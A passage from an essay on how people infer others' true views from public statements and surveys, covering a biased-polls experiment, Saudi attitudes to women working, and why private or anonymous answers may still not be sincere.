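Members of a group also have to judge what their neighbours really think from what they say. *Inference from Biased Polls* (Brownback, Burke and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2023) tested how well people do this, using students at the University of Arkansas. One group made real choices about eight actions, such as giving $1 to a children's hospital, giving $1 to a political campaign or stealing $1 from another participant. A second group only said what they would do. In the second group, 75 percent said they would give to the hospital, but only 62 percent of the first group gave.

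Other participants then guessed how many people in the first group had taken each action. They could revise their guesses after seeing a random sample of either real choices or claims. They were reasonably sceptical of the claims and moved their guesses about 31 percent less in response to claims than to real choices.

However, they didn't adjust for the direction of the lie. Suppose a woman first guesses that 60 percent of students gave to the hospital. If 75 percent of a sample then say they would give, she should raise her guess only a little, because people exaggerate their generosity. If only 45 percent say they would, she should lower it a lot, because few people pretend to be meaner than they are. Participants discounted samples that were more generous than their guess, but they treated less generous samples much like samples of real choices, when they should have given them more weight.

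They also failed to discount claims more for the actions that people lied about most, though they could probably have worked out which those were. The researchers asked 39 other students how good each action would make someone look, and these ratings predicted the exaggeration well. An observer could likewise ask a separate group how respectable each answer sounds before deciding how far to trust a poll.

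If people are this clumsy with small gifts, they may also take their neighbours' conventional remarks too seriously, which would help an unpopular norm last. The Saudi national survey fits this idea. Some men guessed what others would say about women working, and some guessed what others really thought. The two sets of guesses were almost the same, so the men seem to have believed that the opposition they imagined was sincere. Researchers sometimes ask people about their neighbours to spare them embarrassment, but this is a poor substitute for asking them about themselves. In Riyadh it would have put support for women working at 63 percent instead of 87.

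### When the private answer is not the truer one

A person's private answer may not be what she really wants, even when it differs from her public one. If the two answers match, she may still be sincere. Blair and colleagues offer two explanations for their results on prejudice: either the lists didn't protect people enough for them to answer truthfully, or people sincerely held the views they reported. Many people believe in their community's norms. Wei Dai's worry, described earlier, was about people who treat their own group's moral rules as facts, and such people would give the same answer to a neighbour, a pollster or a list.

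People still care about their self-image in private, as they do when they give gifts secretly, so a man who would hate to think of himself as a bigot may give the same false answer on an anonymous form. List questions and coin flips can't help with this. Researchers sometimes word the question more forgivingly, for example by first saying that people differ in how closely they follow the rules, but the evidence that this works is mixed.

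Anonymity can also make answers worse. People who will never have to defend their answers have less reason to think about them, and may tick boxes just to finish the survey. Bursztyn and colleagues warn that removing social pressure can lead to random or unusual decisions in experiments. A promise of anonymity may also make people wary, or they may not believe it. As with the hidden likes on X, a private setting reveals little if people don't know about it or don't trust it.

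Some people have no settled view to hide. Suppose a woman tells her neighbours that she supports a homeless shelter on their street, but opposes it in an anonymous survey. She may be hiding her opposition for fear of seeming heartless, or she may have rushed the survey after a bad day and would support the shelter if she thought about it. The observer could give her time to read the plans, then ask her again in private a few weeks later. If she has been hiding her opposition, she should still express it then, while a careless answer may well change. The observer could also attach a small cost to the answer, as the gift card did in Riyadh, to give her a reason to think first.

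Even then, he would have to ask the right question. She may not want the shelter next to her own house but still want every street in the city to take its turn, in which case her private objection and her public support for the rule are both sincere. The earlier method of asking people what they would choose for everyone would reveal her support for the rule, provided she can answer without her neighbours finding out.
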